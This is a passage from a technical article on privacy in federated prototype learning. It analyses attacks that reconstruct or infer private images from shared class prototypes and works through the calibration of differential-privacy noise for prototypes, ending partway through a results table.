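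*Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (2024) reports a similar search, in which the attacker started from random noise and adjusted an image until its features approached the target. The result was a shapeless, noisy picture. The target was a synthetic feature vector drawn from a statistical model of the class, so there was no original photograph to find.

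Zhang and colleagues built each prototype from a single image, so their test had a specific original to recover. They gave the attacker the pretrained encoder and ran the search for a million iterations without recovering the image. They attribute the failure to "the security of using prototypes", not to noise, so the result isn't evidence that noise blocks the attack. It also isn't evidence that averaging blocks it, because a prototype made from one image involves no averaging.

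Zhang and colleagues conclude in the paper that raw data "remain unrecoverable", and their project page calls reconstruction "extremely difficult". The test shows only that this search failed on these images. The million iterations add less evidence than they seem to, because once the candidate's features match the prototype, further steps provide no way to distinguish the true image from others that match equally well. To do that, the attacker needs some knowledge of what photographs look like, which the basic search lacks.

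### Decoders and image generators

An attacker who has the encoder can run public images through it to collect pairs of features and images, then train a decoder to turn features back into images. *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10. The attacker trained a generative model on pairs made from the benchmark's training images and applied it to the features of private test images. The reconstructions resembled the originals closely enough that the researchers concluded clients should not share raw features. The attack worked even better on masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.

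These results are directly relevant to Zhang and colleagues' single-image test, because a prototype made from one image is a raw feature vector. However, *Parametric Feature Transfer* used a ResNet-50 encoder for CIFAR-10, while MPFT uses versions of CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with their captions. The attacker in *Parametric Feature Transfer* also had training images from the same collection as the private ones.

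In *TrustCLIP*, Athanasiou, Petrov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images from CLIP features using IP-Adapter, a public tool that feeds the features into the image generator Stable Diffusion. The generated pictures closely matched the originals, preserving the layout, people's poses, and sensitive details such as skin tone, apparent age and facial expression. The generator has already learned what photographs look like, so the features only need to specify which photograph to produce.

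This still doesn't prove that an attacker could recover MPFT's images. Athanasiou and colleagues' attacker received a sequence of vectors for each image, including vectors for its separate patches, whereas MPFT uploads only one vector per image, which holds less detail about where things are. But their result makes it risky to infer from a failed pixel search that CLIP features are safe.

Some attacks on individual features fail. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (2026) reports structural similarity scores below 0.17 for CIFAR-10 reconstructions, with both pretrained encoders and encoders trained from scratch. None of the reconstructions clearly revealed what the original showed. The researchers treat this as an indication from one experimental setup and leave a fuller study of attacks for later. These attacks probably failed where others succeeded because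 of both the encoder and the attacker's method.

A generative model could also replace the smoothness penalty in prototype inversion. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) uses one to keep images reconstructed from federated model updates close to realistic images. Its reconstructions on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet were sharper than those of earlier attacks, and the generative model did not have to be trained on the clients' own dataset. The experiments covered only updates, not prototypes.

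Realistic pictures would make the results harder to judge, because a generator fills in whatever the features leave out. From a prototype averaged from 100 retinas, it could produce a convincing photograph of a retina that belongs to nobody. To show that the attack recovers private data, researchers have to compare its output with the private photographs and check that it resembles them more closely than an image the attacker could have produced without the prototype.

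### One photograph, two photographs, many

How much a prototype reveals about its inputs depends first on how many examples it averages. If it is computed from one photograph, it is that photograph's feature vector, so any attack that works on individual feature vectors works on it.

With two photographs, the attacker knows only the sum of their features. Suppose the features are (2, 0) and (4, 2), so the prototype is (3, 1). Photographs with features (0, 1) and (6, 1) would give the same prototype, as would infinitely many other pairs. An image whose own features are (3, 1) would match it perfectly and still be neither of the hospital's photographs. But if the attacker already has the first photograph, simple subtraction gives the features of the second:

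$$f(x_2) = 2p - f(x_1) = (6, 2) - (2, 0) = (4, 2)$$

The same subtraction works for any class size *n* if the attacker knows every other photograph in the class:

$$f(x_n) = np - \big(f(x_1) + \cdots + f(x_{n-1})\big)$$

Few real attackers know that much, but averaging alone does not protect against one who does. Differential privacy has to protect the last patient even from that attacker.

If the hospital adds a third photograph with features (3, 1), the prototype is still (3, 1), and a search could by chance return this photograph. The attacker could not tell whether it had found a real patient or one of the many other images that match.

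Changes between uploads can isolate a patient without any inside knowledge. Suppose the hospital later adds a fourth photograph and uploads a new prototype, (4, 1), from the same frozen encoder. The server multiplies each prototype by its class size and subtracts:

$$f(x_4) = 4\,(4, 1) - 3\,(3, 1) = (7, 1)$$

For this attack, the server needs the class sizes, which it also needs in FedProto to weight the clients' prototypes. MPFT requires only one round of uploads, so the attack is possible only if the hospitals run MPFT again after admitting new patients.

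Participants can use the same arithmetic on one another. If only two hospitals have data for a class, each can subtract its own contribution from the global prototype and recover the other's prototype, provided it knows both class sizes.

In FedProto the encoder changes every round, so subtracting one round's prototype from the next no longer isolates a new photograph. But each round also gives the attacker a new prototype computed from largely the same data. If the attacker also had the encoder from each round, it could look for a set of photographs that matches all the prototypes, which would rule out many sets that match only one. Wang and colleagues attacked each round's prototypes separately, so their results don't show how much better a combined attack would do.

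### Evidence that averaging helps

*Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout* (2023) describes an early attempt to invert class averages. The researchers adapted a generative attack on gradients to the prototypes in their system, ReBaFL, but recovered little about the raw images. They suggest three reasons: short feature vectors hold less information than gradients, averaging conceals individual images, and the hidden layers of a complex network make it hard to recover an image by matching features alone. Averaging is the most convincing reason, because the other two would also protect individual feature vectors, and later attacks have reconstructed images from those.

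*Parametric Feature Transfer* offers a more direct comparison. In its system, FedPFT, each client fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the features of each class and uploads the distributions' parameters instead of individual features. The server can then draw synthetic feature vectors from these distributions. The researchers ran the same trained decoder on the real and synthetic features.

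They matched each private image with the most similar picture in the attacker's whole set of reconstructions, then scored the 1 per cent of private images with the closest matches. As a baseline, they treated the attacker's own training images as if they were reconstructions:

| Source of the attacker's pictures | Perceptual distance (lower is closer) | Structural similarity (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
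| Individual features | 0.257 | 0.535 |
| Features drawn from FedPFT's distributions | 0.423 | 0.508 |
| The attacker's own training images | 0.389 | 0.500 |

The reconstructions from FedPFT were about as close to the private images as pictures the attacker already had. The reconstructions scored slightly better on structural similarity and worse on perceptual distance. Without this comparison, a structural similarity of 0.508 would look like a substantial leak.

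FedPFT's uploads contain more information than a plain mean because they also describe how the features spread around it. A plain mean should therefore be at least as hard to decode, but this reasoning applies only to large classes such as those in CIFAR-10.

### What MPFT uploads as a prototype

MPFT can make prototypes in three ways. Mean sampling uploads the average of all the feature vectors in a class, cluster sampling uploads the centres of groups of similar vectors, and random sampling uploads some of the vectors unchanged. For cluster and random sampling, the number of vectors uploaded per class is the class size times a sampling rate, rounded up.

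Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 50 classes from DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, such as paintings and quick drawings. Each client held one style:

| Method and rate | Upload for a class of 100 images | Accuracy on the client's own style | Accuracy on other clients' styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 average | 78.1% | 80.8% |
| Cluster, 0.1 | 10 centres, averaging 10 images each | 79.6% | 79.5% |
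| Cluster, 0.3 | 30 centres, averaging about 3 each | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| Random, 0.1 | 10 individual vectors | 79.0% | 79.5% |
| Random, 0.3 | 30 individual vectors | 82.9% | 82.4% |

Random sampling at a rate of 0.3 sends the server the features of nearly a third of the client's images. The attacker can treat each image's features like intermediate features in split learning, except that here it also has the encoder.

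Cluster sampling falls between the two, but its protection is uneven. Groups can vary in size, and a photograph unlike any other may form its own group, whose "centre" is then that photograph's feature vector. A patient with an unusual retina is therefore more likely to be exposed than one whose photograph resembles many others, and is probably also easier to recognise.

The two more revealing methods, at a rate of 0.3, were also the most accurate, so a hospital that chooses its settings by accuracy alone would lose most of the protection from averaging. Zhang and colleagues used mean sampling, the safest of the three methods, when they tested how noise affects accuracy.

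### What the average gives away

Even a mean over a large class reveals what its members have in common. In *PROTEAN*, Chennoufi, Han and colleagues (2025) measured this for a system in which organisations jointly train models to detect cyberattacks. Each class is a type of network traffic, such as normal traffic or port scanning, and each record is a list of measurements. The organisations share both prototypes and model weights, so the server has each participant's encoder. The attack uses the same search without the smoothness penalty.

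Chennoufi and colleagues compared the recovered record with the average record for the class. The mean squared error was 74.10 on one dataset, against 1,112.75 for a random guess, and 66.89 on the other, against 1,380.42. The attack's error was more than 90 per cent lower than a random guess's on both datasets, presumably partly because a traffic record has far fewer values than a photograph.

The PROTEAN paper concludes that inversion recovers at most the average profile of a class and can't uncover accurate private information about the training data. The first claim is consistent with how averaging works. But the paper's error measure compares the reconstruction only with the class average, so it doesn't measure how close the attacker came to any individual record. The paper also averages the errors over all of a participant's classes, which can hide the results for small classes. Those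 results matter because PROTEAN is meant to help with attacks that a participant has rarely seen, and the average profile of a class with one or two records is close to the records themselves.

An average profile can itself also be sensitive. In a face-recognition system where each class is a person, averaging 50 photographs of someone hides the individual photographs but not the person's face. For the hospitals, the average might reveal the typical age of patients with a disease, or which camera a clinic uses.

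An attacker can measure such traits without reconstructing anything. Suppose it trains a linear classifier for some attribute on public images passed through the same encoder. The classifier gives a photograph the score *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*, where the vector *w* and the number *b* come from training. Its score for the prototype is then exactly the average of its scores for the private photographs:

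$$w \cdot p + b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w \cdot f(x_i) + b\big)$$

If the classifier gave every man a score of 1 and every woman −1, a prototype that scored 0.6 would come from a class that is 80 per cent men. Real scores vary more, so the estimate would be rougher. If the class contains only one photograph, the attacker gets that patient's score.

CLIP makes this easier because its text encoder turns descriptions into vectors that can be compared with image features. MPFT uses the encoder to build a classifier from class names, and an attacker could compare a prototype with descriptions of other traits in the same way. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that attackers may still be able to infer attributes or membership from the statistical information in prototypes.

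In *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) inferred the content of images from individual feature vectors without reconstructing the pictures. Their attack worked on several commercial and open encoders, including CLIP. It relies on images with similar meanings having nearby features, which remains true after the attacker aligns one feature space with another. Because the attack uses vectors for single images, it applies most directly to random sampling and to classes with only one image. An attacker who applied it to a class mean should learn mainly what the images in that class have in common.

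Inferring the attribute of one person in a large class is much harder. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes an attack on model updates by someone who knows everything about each record except one sensitive attribute. The attacker tries different values for it and keeps those whose gradients best match the client's update. In one experiment, the attack was right 60 per cent of the time when the client had 64 records, but no better than guessing with 256. A prototype should likewise reveal less about each person's attribute as the class grows, but the share of the class with the attribute doesn't become harder to estimate.

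Kim and colleagues suggest that a client with very few labelled examples of a class could withhold its prototype. They argue that little is lost, because a mean of so few examples is unreliable anyway. That works when other clients have plenty of examples, but when a disease is rare everywhere, the few hospitals that have seen it hold the prototypes that the others most need. PROTEAN shows how much sharing can matter in such cases. One participant had no examples of four types of cyberattack and detected none of them when it trained alone. With shared prototypes and weights, it detected between 77 and 100 per cent of each type.

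## How much noise a differentially private prototype needs

Averaging alone does not guarantee privacy, so a hospital that wants a guarantee has to clip its feature vectors and add noise to the prototypes. The standard method, which Wang and colleagues call isotropic Gaussian prototype perturbation, adds the same amount of noise to every coordinate. For ε = 1, 20 rounds and a class of 100 photographs, the noise vector is about ten times as long as the longest possible prototype.

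### Clip, average, add noise

In each round, the hospital does the following for each class:

1. It computes the feature vector *z*<sub>i</sub> of each photograph and clips it to length *R*:

$$\bar z_i = z_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{R}{\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)$$

2. It averages the *n* clipped vectors to get the prototype *p*.
3. It calculates the sensitivity, Δ = 2*R*/*n*.
4. It draws fresh Gaussian noise for every coordinate, with standard deviation σΔ, and uploads *p* plus the noise.

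The three photographs have features (2, 0), (4, 2) and (3, 1). If *R* is 3, clipping leaves (2, 0) unchanged and shrinks the other two to about (2.68, 1.34) and (2.85, 0.95), which moves the prototype from (3, 1) to about (2.51, 0.76). The sensitivity is 2 × 3/3 = 2, so even a noise multiplier of 1 would add noise to each coordinate that is nearly as large as the prototype.

A hospital can release prototypes for all its classes at the same ε as for one if each photograph belongs to a single class and any replacement has the same label, because replacing a photograph then changes only one prototype. If a chest X-ray shows three diseases and counts towards three classes, replacing it can change three prototypes, so the noise multiplier has to be √3 times larger to keep the same ε.

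### Calculating the multiplier for 20 rounds

The multiplier σ has to cover the prototypes from every round. Wang and colleagues give the requirement as

$$\sigma \ge \frac{c_1\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where *T* is the number of rounds and *c*<sub>1</sub> is a constant whose value they don't state. Their main experiments use ε = 1, δ = 0.00001, 20 rounds and feature vectors with 512 numbers. To find the actual amount of noise, the hospital needs an accounting method.

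The crudest method splits the privacy budget evenly, giving each round ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0000005. Pham and colleagues' formula for a single release then requires a noise multiplier of about 109.

Zero-concentrated differential privacy needs far less noise. It describes the privacy loss of a release by a single number, ρ, which is 1/(2σ²) for Gaussian noise. The values for successive releases add up, and the total converts to ε by

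$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Here ln(1/δ) is 11.513. Solving for ε = 1 gives

$$\sqrt{\rho} = \sqrt{11.513 + 1} - \sqrt{11.513} \approx 0.1443$$

so the hospital can spend a total ρ of about 0.0208. Twenty rounds use 20/(2σ²), which means

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{20}{2 \times 0.0208}} \approx 21.9$$

Wang and colleagues' proofs use a closely related method, Rényi differential privacy, which also gives 21.9. The missing constant *c*<sub>1</sub> is therefore about 1.44 in this case.

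The conversion from ρ to ε is slightly pessimistic. Gaussian differential privacy, the framework on which Su (2021) and co-authors base a record-level guarantee for federated learning, avoids this loss. In the worst case, 20 releases with multiplier σ reveal exactly as much as one release with multiplier σ/√20. Writing μ = √*T*/σ, the exact relation between ε and δ is

$$\delta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right)$$

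where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 16.7, μ is 0.268 and the two terms are about 0.000159 and 0.000149. Their difference is the required 0.00001, so a multiplier of about 17 is enough. A hospital that uses 21.9 gets a stronger guarantee than it asked for, with ε about 0.74.

The multiplier is nearly inversely proportional to ε. With zero-concentrated accounting, it falls to 11.2 at ε = 2 and rises to 43.4 at ε = 0.5.

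### When the noise is as long as the prototype

Suppose *R* is 10 and the class has 100 photographs. The sensitivity is 0.2, so each coordinate gets noise with a standard deviation of 21.9 × 0.2, or about 4.4. Across 512 coordinates, the noise vector has a typical length of

$$4.38 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 99$$

The prototype is an average of vectors no longer than 10, so it can't be longer than 10. The tighter accounting reduces the noise to about 75.

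For *d* coordinates, the ratio of the noise's typical length to the prototype's maximum length is

$$\frac{\sigma\,(2R/n)\sqrt{d}}{R} = \frac{2\sigma\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

The two lengths are equal when *n* = 2σ√*d*, which is about 990 here. The clipping threshold *R* cancels out, so a hospital can't improve the ratio of the two lengths by changing *R*. Setting *R* well above the length of its real features can make the ratio worse in practice, because the noise grows and the prototype doesn't. If *R* is too small, clipping removes the differences in length between feature vectors but preserves their directions.

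The number of rounds matters a great deal, as the class sizes at which the two lengths are equal show:

| Rounds | Multiplier, zero-concentrated accounting | Class size | Multiplier, exact accounting | Class size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 222 | 3.7 | 169 |
| 20 | 21.9 | 992 | 16.7 | 755 |
| 50 | 34.7 | 1,568 | 26.4 | 1,194 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 2,218 | 37.3 | 1,688 |

The table assumes ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and 512 coordinates. If the encoder and the data stay the same between rounds, the hospital can avoid the extra noise by adding noise once and sending the same noisy prototype every time, which counts as a single release.

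Real prototypes are shorter than the maximum because the features of different photographs don't all point the same way. If every clipped vector has length *R* and the average cosine similarity between two photographs is 0.5, the mean of a large class has a length of about 0.71*R*. The noise is then as long as the mean when the class has about 1,400 photographs, instead of 990.

A prototype can still be useful when the noise vector is much longer than the prototype itself, because the noise is spread over 512 directions and only a few of them may matter for telling two classes apart. In the example with 100 photographs, the noise along the prototype's own direction is 4.4, against a signal of up to 10. Averaging over hospitals also reduces the noise. If 20 hospitals each upload a prototype from 100 photographs, the noise in the server's average has a length of about 22 instead of 99.

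### Noise with no stated ε

Many prototype systems add noise without this calculation. In MPFT, Zhang and colleagues perturb each prototype by

$$\tilde p = p + q \cdot \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

The standard deviation of the noise is the product of *q* and *s*, so only the product matters. For example, *q* = 0.1 with *s* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2 with *s* = 0.05 both give 0.01, and Zhang and colleagues report identical accuracy for the two settings. They consider *q* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05 sufficient for privacy, citing DBE, an earlier federated learning method.

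An appendix to their paper relates the noise to the privacy budget, but any such relation depends on the sensitivity, and neither the noise formula nor the prototype algorithm bounds it by clipping the features or otherwise limiting their length. DBE also can't show how much noise is enough for MPFT, because a different encoder may produce features of a different size, and the classes may have different numbers of examples.

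CLIP features are often scaled to length 1 before use. If a client did this to every feature vector before averaging, *R* would be 1 and the noise would have a definite ε. That ε would still depend heavily on the class size. For noise of 0.01 and a single upload, with δ = 0.00001, zero-concentrated accounting gives:

| Maximum feature length | 10 images in the class | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
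| 1 | ε ≈ 296 | ε ≈ 11.6 | ε ≈ 0.98 |
| 10 | ε ≈ 21,000 | ε ≈ 296 | ε ≈ 11.6 |
| No known limit | None | None | None |

The same noise can give a strong guarantee for a common disease and almost none for a rare one. If feature vectors have no maximum length, no fixed amount of noise gives any finite ε with a small δ, because a single photograph could move the mean far enough to be detected despite the noise.

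Pixels have a limited range, so a fixed encoder usually has a maximum output length. But someone has to prove what it is, and it may be far greater than the length of any real image's features. The longest vector in the private data can't be used instead, because a single patient's photograph may determine its length. A similar problem can arise when a hospital clips properly but tunes *R*. Wang and colleagues choose *R* from 5, 10, 15 and 20 by grid search. If such a search uses private data, its result also depends on the patients, and the stated ε doesn't cover the search.

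Wang and colleagues list FedPLVM and MPFT among the methods whose noise lacks a formal guarantee. *Taming Cross-Domain Representation Variance in Federated Prototype Learning with Heterogeneous Data Domains* (2024) introduced FedPLVM, in which clients upload cluster centres for each class. On Office-10, a benchmark of everyday objects in ten classes, each client has 100 training images and training takes 80 rounds. Even if each client uploaded just one mean per class, averaged over about ten images, noise calibrated to ε = 1 would be nearly 200 times as long as the longest possible prototype.

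*FedDAP* (2026) describes a system for clients whose images differ in style, such as photographs and sketches. Its algorithm computes ordinary class means without clipping, and its experiments run for 100 rounds. Adding a fixed amount of noise to those means would leave the same gap as in MPFT. Clients in FedDAP and FedPLVM, like those in ProtoFSSL, also upload their model weights, and noise on the prototypes doesn't protect those weights.

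### When the class size is private

The sensitivity 2*R*/*n* is correct if the replacement photograph has the same label as the original. But the label is often the most private part of a medical record, and a hospital may want to hide which disease a patient has. Wang and colleagues' definition of adjacent datasets doesn't say whether the label can change.

If the label changes, one class loses a photograph and another gains one. Each mean still moves by at most 2*R* divided by the larger of the class's sizes before and after the change. Because two prototypes move, the multiplier must be up to √2 times larger, or about 31 for 20 rounds.

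The noise also reveals the class size. A hospital that scales its noise to 2*R*/*n* adds about 1 per cent more noise with 99 photographs than with 100. An attacker who knows the encoder and all the other records can subtract the known average and measure the noise. Over 20 rounds of 512 coordinates, the attacker collects 10,240 noise samples, enough to tell 99 photographs from 100 about 76 per cent of the time if both were equally likely beforehand. The limit for ε = 1 is 73 per cent, so the guarantee fails. A larger multiplier doesn't help, because it increases both amounts of noise by the same factor.

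In FedProto, the server already has the class sizes, so it doesn't need to measure the noise to work them out. The hospital could declare its class sizes public, which is reasonable if it already publishes them. The guarantee would then protect the content of a photograph, but someone who knew every other patient's diagnosis could work out the last patient's from the totals.

To protect the label too, the hospital can add noise to each class's sum instead of its mean, and publish a separate noisy count. The server divides the noisy sum by the noisy count to estimate the mean. Replacing a photograph with another from the same class moves that class's sum by up to 2*R*. If the label changes, two sums each move by up to *R*, a combined movement of up to √2*R*. Noise scaled to 2*R* covers both cases and doesn't depend on the class size.

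If the hospital uses a tenth of its total ρ to publish the counts once, the noise on the sums rises by about 5 per cent, and each count gets noise with a standard deviation of about 22. That is a large error for a class of 100, but dividing by the wrong count changes only the prototype's length, so methods that compare directions by cosine similarity would be unaffected.

The number of uploads can also reveal that a patient is in the data. A hospital that sends a prototype only for diseases it has seen reveals when it gets its first case of one. To hide this, it would have to upload something for every class, including pure noise for the empty ones. Adding noise to the vectors also doesn't hide how many there are. With MPFT's cluster or random sampling at a rate of 0.1, a class of 100 photographs produces 10 vectors and a class of 101 produces 11.

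### Cluster centres can move much further

Cluster centres preserve some of the variation within a class that a single mean loses. In FedPLVM's tests on five collections of digit images, replacing each client's class means with cluster centres raised average accuracy from 66.40 to 69.48 per cent. But each centre averages fewer images than the class mean, so it needs more noise. Wang and colleagues set each centre's sensitivity at 2*R* divided by the number of images in the cluster.

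This formula is correct only if the other photographs stay in the same clusters. Clustering assigns each photograph partly on the basis of all the others, so replacing one can reassign many. Suppose a class has 100 photographs with features on a line and *R* = 10. There are 33 photographs at −10, 33 at 0 and 34 at 10, and the hospital divides them into two clusters so as to minimise the squared distances to the centres. Replacing one photograph changes which side the middle group joins:

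| Photographs at −10, 0 and 10 | Best clusters | Centres |
|---|---|---|
| 33, 33 and 34 | The middle group joins the left | −5 and 10 |
| 34, 33 and 33 | The middle group joins the right | −10 and 5 |

Both centres move by 5. With clusters of 66 and 34 photographs, the formula gives sensitivities of only 0.30 and 0.59. If a hospital used those values and expected ε = 1 after 20 rounds, a shift like this in every round would by itself raise ε to about 25. The amount of noise would reveal even more, because the left cluster shrinks from 66 photographs to 34 and its noise nearly doubles, which is easy to detect across 512 coordinates.

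The example is contrived so that a single replacement changes the clustering a lot. Most replacements in real data would move the centres much less, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case. Wang and colleagues apply this principle elsewhere in their method, which uses the private data to choose the coordinates that get less noise. The client never uploads this choice, but they include it in the privacy accounting because it affects the released prototypes, just as cluster assignments do.

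A safer method is to assign each photograph to a group without looking at the others. The hospital could take fixed centres from public data, or use the global prototypes from the previous round if the clients had added properly calibrated noise to them. It would assign each photograph to the nearest centre and release noisy sums and counts for the groups. Replacing one photograph could then affect at most two groups. The hospital could also use a differentially private clustering algorithm, which would need its own share of the privacy budget.

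Even with fixed assignments, small clusters need a lot of noise. In FedPLVM's digit experiments, the five clients together produced about 101 centres for ten classes, or roughly two per class for each client. Each client had about ten images per class, so a typical centre was the average of about five images. Noise calibrated to ε = 1 over the 50 rounds would be a vector more than 300 times as long as the longest possible centre.

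When a client uploads individual feature vectors, as in MPFT's random sampling, there is no averaging to reduce the noise. Keeping secret which photographs the client selected reduces the noise somewhat, but even for a single upload at a sampling rate of 0.3, the noise would still be more than 100 times as long as a clipped vector.

### Encoders trained on the same patients

The sensitivity calculation for a mean also assumes that replacing one photograph leaves the features of all the others unchanged. This is true for an encoder that never learns from the hospital's data, but may not be in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where each client trains the encoder's adapters on its own images. In each round, the client uploads its prototypes and then trains locally for two epochs, so from the second round onward, the encoder that produces the prototypes may have learned from the photograph that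 the noise is supposed to hide.

Suppose *R* is 10, the class has 100 photographs, and replacing one changes the adapters enough to move every other feature vector by 0.1 in the same direction. The replacement itself can move the mean by 0.2. The change in the adapters moves it by about another 0.1, which averaging doesn't reduce because all the vectors move together. If this happened in every round, ε would rise from 1 to about 1.5. One photograph probably has less influence on training in a larger dataset, but without a proven limit, the only safe bound on the mean's movement is 2*R*, which requires 100 times as much noise for a class of 100.

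Wang and colleagues treat local training as using no privacy budget because it happens on the client. But the trained adapters affect the prototypes the client releases in the next round, so the proof of ε = 1 doesn't cover private information that leaks through the adapters. The measured results of attacks on those prototypes remain valid.

The hospital can close the gap by training its adapters with DP-SGD and counting the privacy loss from both the training and the prototypes towards the total ρ. If each takes half, the noise multiplier for the prototypes rises from 21.9 to about 31. The training noise may also make the features less useful.

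MPFT avoids the problem because its encoder is public and frozen and its clients upload prototypes only once. With clipping and public class sizes, its class means would need a noise multiplier of only 4.9. As Wang and colleagues note, the server can then train an adapter on the noisy prototypes and send it to the clients without further privacy loss. A client could also use that adapter to compute later prototypes, because the adapter depends on the private photographs only through noisy releases whose privacy loss the client has already counted. The problem returns if the client first fine-tunes the adapter on its own photographs.

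## What attacks recover from noisy prototypes

Noise calibrated to ε = 1 should hide a small class almost completely and leave a large one recognisable, because the noise shrinks as the class grows. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they attacked FedProto on three image benchmarks. Without noise, the inverted input matched the right class every time. At ε = 1, it matched 20 per cent of the time on the benchmark with the smallest classes and 83 per cent on the one with the largest. Their membership attack was no better than guessing on two of the three benchmarks.

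This is only modest evidence of privacy, because the server normally knows the class already and the membership attack was weak even without noise. Differential privacy places mathematical limits on any attack, which is a better reason to trust properly calibrated noise.

### Inverting the prototypes

Office–Caltech contains photographs of ten kinds of object, PACS contains seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Digits combines four collections of digit images. Each benchmark had four clients, one for each source or style. Wang and colleagues attacked every client's prototypes in each round, using the pixel search described earlier. They counted a match when the recovered image's features were closer to the target class's prototype than to any other:

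| Benchmark | Guessing | No noise | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office–Caltech | 10% | 100% | 33% | 20% |
| PACS | 14% | 100% | 66% | 54% |
| Digits | 10% | 100% | 97% | 83% |

These figures are for ordinary Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues' own method, which adds less noise to the coordinates that best separate the classes, had almost the same match rates at ε = 1: 21, 56 and 83 per cent.

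### Whether class size explains the difference

Wang and colleagues don't report how many images each class had, but the sizes of the public benchmarks allow a rough estimate. Clients trained on 10 per cent of Digits and 30 per cent of Office–Caltech and PACS. If the researchers first held out a fifth of Office–Caltech and PACS for testing, each client had about 4 to 27 images per class on Office–Caltech, 57 to 135 on PACS and 73 to 730 on Digits. The smallest Office–Caltech client drew on DSLR, which has only 157 photographs.

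A simple model can test whether these sizes account for the match rates. Suppose the true means of the *C* classes all lie a distance *R* apart, where *R* is the clipping threshold. The noise moves a prototype towards any other class mean by a random amount with standard deviation 2*R*σ/*n*, and a mismatch occurs when the prototype ends up closer to another mean. The chance of a match is then

$$\Pr[\text{match}] = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(g + \frac{n}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)^{C-1}\right]$$

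where *g* is a standard normal variable and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The predictions below use the multipliers from zero-concentrated accounting, 21.9 for ε = 1 and 11.2 for ε = 2:

| Benchmark | Predicted at ε = 1 | Reported at ε = 1 | Predicted at ε = 2 | Reported at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office–Caltech | 15% | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| PACS | 53% | 54% | 83% | 66% |
| Digits | 74% | 83% | 92% | 97% |

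The model leaves out the image search and uses a guessed value for the distance between classes, so the close agreement for PACS at ε = 1 is partly luck. But it ranks the benchmarks correctly and predicts roughly how much they differ, which supports class size as the main explanation.

The comparison also suggests that the researchers added about as much noise as the theory requires. With a tenth of that noise, the model predicts a match rate of about 64 per cent on Office–Caltech at ε = 1, far above the reported 20 per cent. But the comparison can't determine the constant that Wang and colleagues leave unstated in their noise formula, because half the noise would fit equally well if the class means were half as far apart.

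### What a match is worth to an attacker

In FedProto, a client uploads each prototype with its class label, because the server has to know which prototypes to average. An attacker who recovers the class therefore learns nothing secret. The 83 per cent match rate on Digits is more a measure of how useful a single noisy prototype still is. It doesn't mean that the noise failed, because differential privacy is supposed to leave facts about a large class visible.

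Cosine similarity is also hard to interpret. At ε = 1, the similarity between the recovered features and the target prototype fell from 0.9999 to 0.64 on Office–Caltech, 0.73 on PACS and 0.83 on Digits. Wang and colleagues treat lower values as stronger privacy, but the target is the noisy prototype. On Office–Caltech, the calibrated noise would be at least 37 times as long as the longest possible true prototype, so the true prototype would typically have a similarity below 0.1 to the noisy one. An attacker who removed the noise perfectly would therefore score far worse than one who reproduced it. A score of 0.64 mostly reflects how closely the encoder's output can match a noisy vector when the search can choose any pixels.

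The third measure is the distance between the recovered features and the features of real images in the class. At ε = 1, this distance rose from 258 to 2,215 on Office–Caltech, from 334 to 1,621 on PACS and from 305 to 989 on Digits. The recovered inputs therefore became less typical of their classes, but without a score for unrelated real images, it is hard to tell how much information an attacker could still recover.

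Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, use a stricter test, counting a reconstruction as successful only if it is closer to the private image than any image in the attacker's own data. Their attack on MNIST classifiers had a mean squared error of 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the nearest image the attacker already had.

The attack on model updates in *Federated Art Chase* (2026) produced recognisable lines, triangles and stars, but did not recover the unusual drawings that clients held. Each reconstruction was about as similar to any private drawing of the same class as to the one it was paired with. Without this comparison, the recognisable shapes could be mistaken for recovered drawings. A few reconstructions did contain traces of a particular drawing, such as two loops in a line, that the average scores would not reveal.

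Chennoufi and colleagues also tested noise on their prototypes of network traffic. Their main measure, the mean squared error, may understate how well the attack worked without noise, because measurements with large values dominate it. They also report a signal-to-noise ratio that scales each measurement by its range. By this ratio, the attack scored 31.8 decibels on one dataset and 33.2 on the other, compared with 11.8 and 14.1 for random guesses. A 20-decibel gap means a hundredfold difference in squared error.

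Chennoufi and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise raised the reconstruction error and hardly changed detection performance, but they conclude that the noise only reduces the privacy risk and doesn't remove it. They add noise of a chosen variance without clipping the features, so their results can't be tied to a particular ε. They also measure only how well the noise hides the class average, which a differentially private prototype of a large class is not meant to hide.

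### Testing whether a photograph was in the data

Membership inference is closer to what differential privacy is designed to prevent. In Wang and colleagues' attack, the attacker computes a photograph's features with the client's encoder and measures their squared distance from the noisy prototype for the photograph's class. A small distance suggests that the photograph was in the client's training data.

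The researchers summarise the results in several ways. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random member looks more like a member than a random outsider does, so guessing gives 0.5. The true positive rate is the share of members the attacker identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of outsiders it wrongly accuses. The advantage is the difference between the two rates at a chosen threshold:

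| Benchmark | AUC, without noise and at ε = 1 | True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
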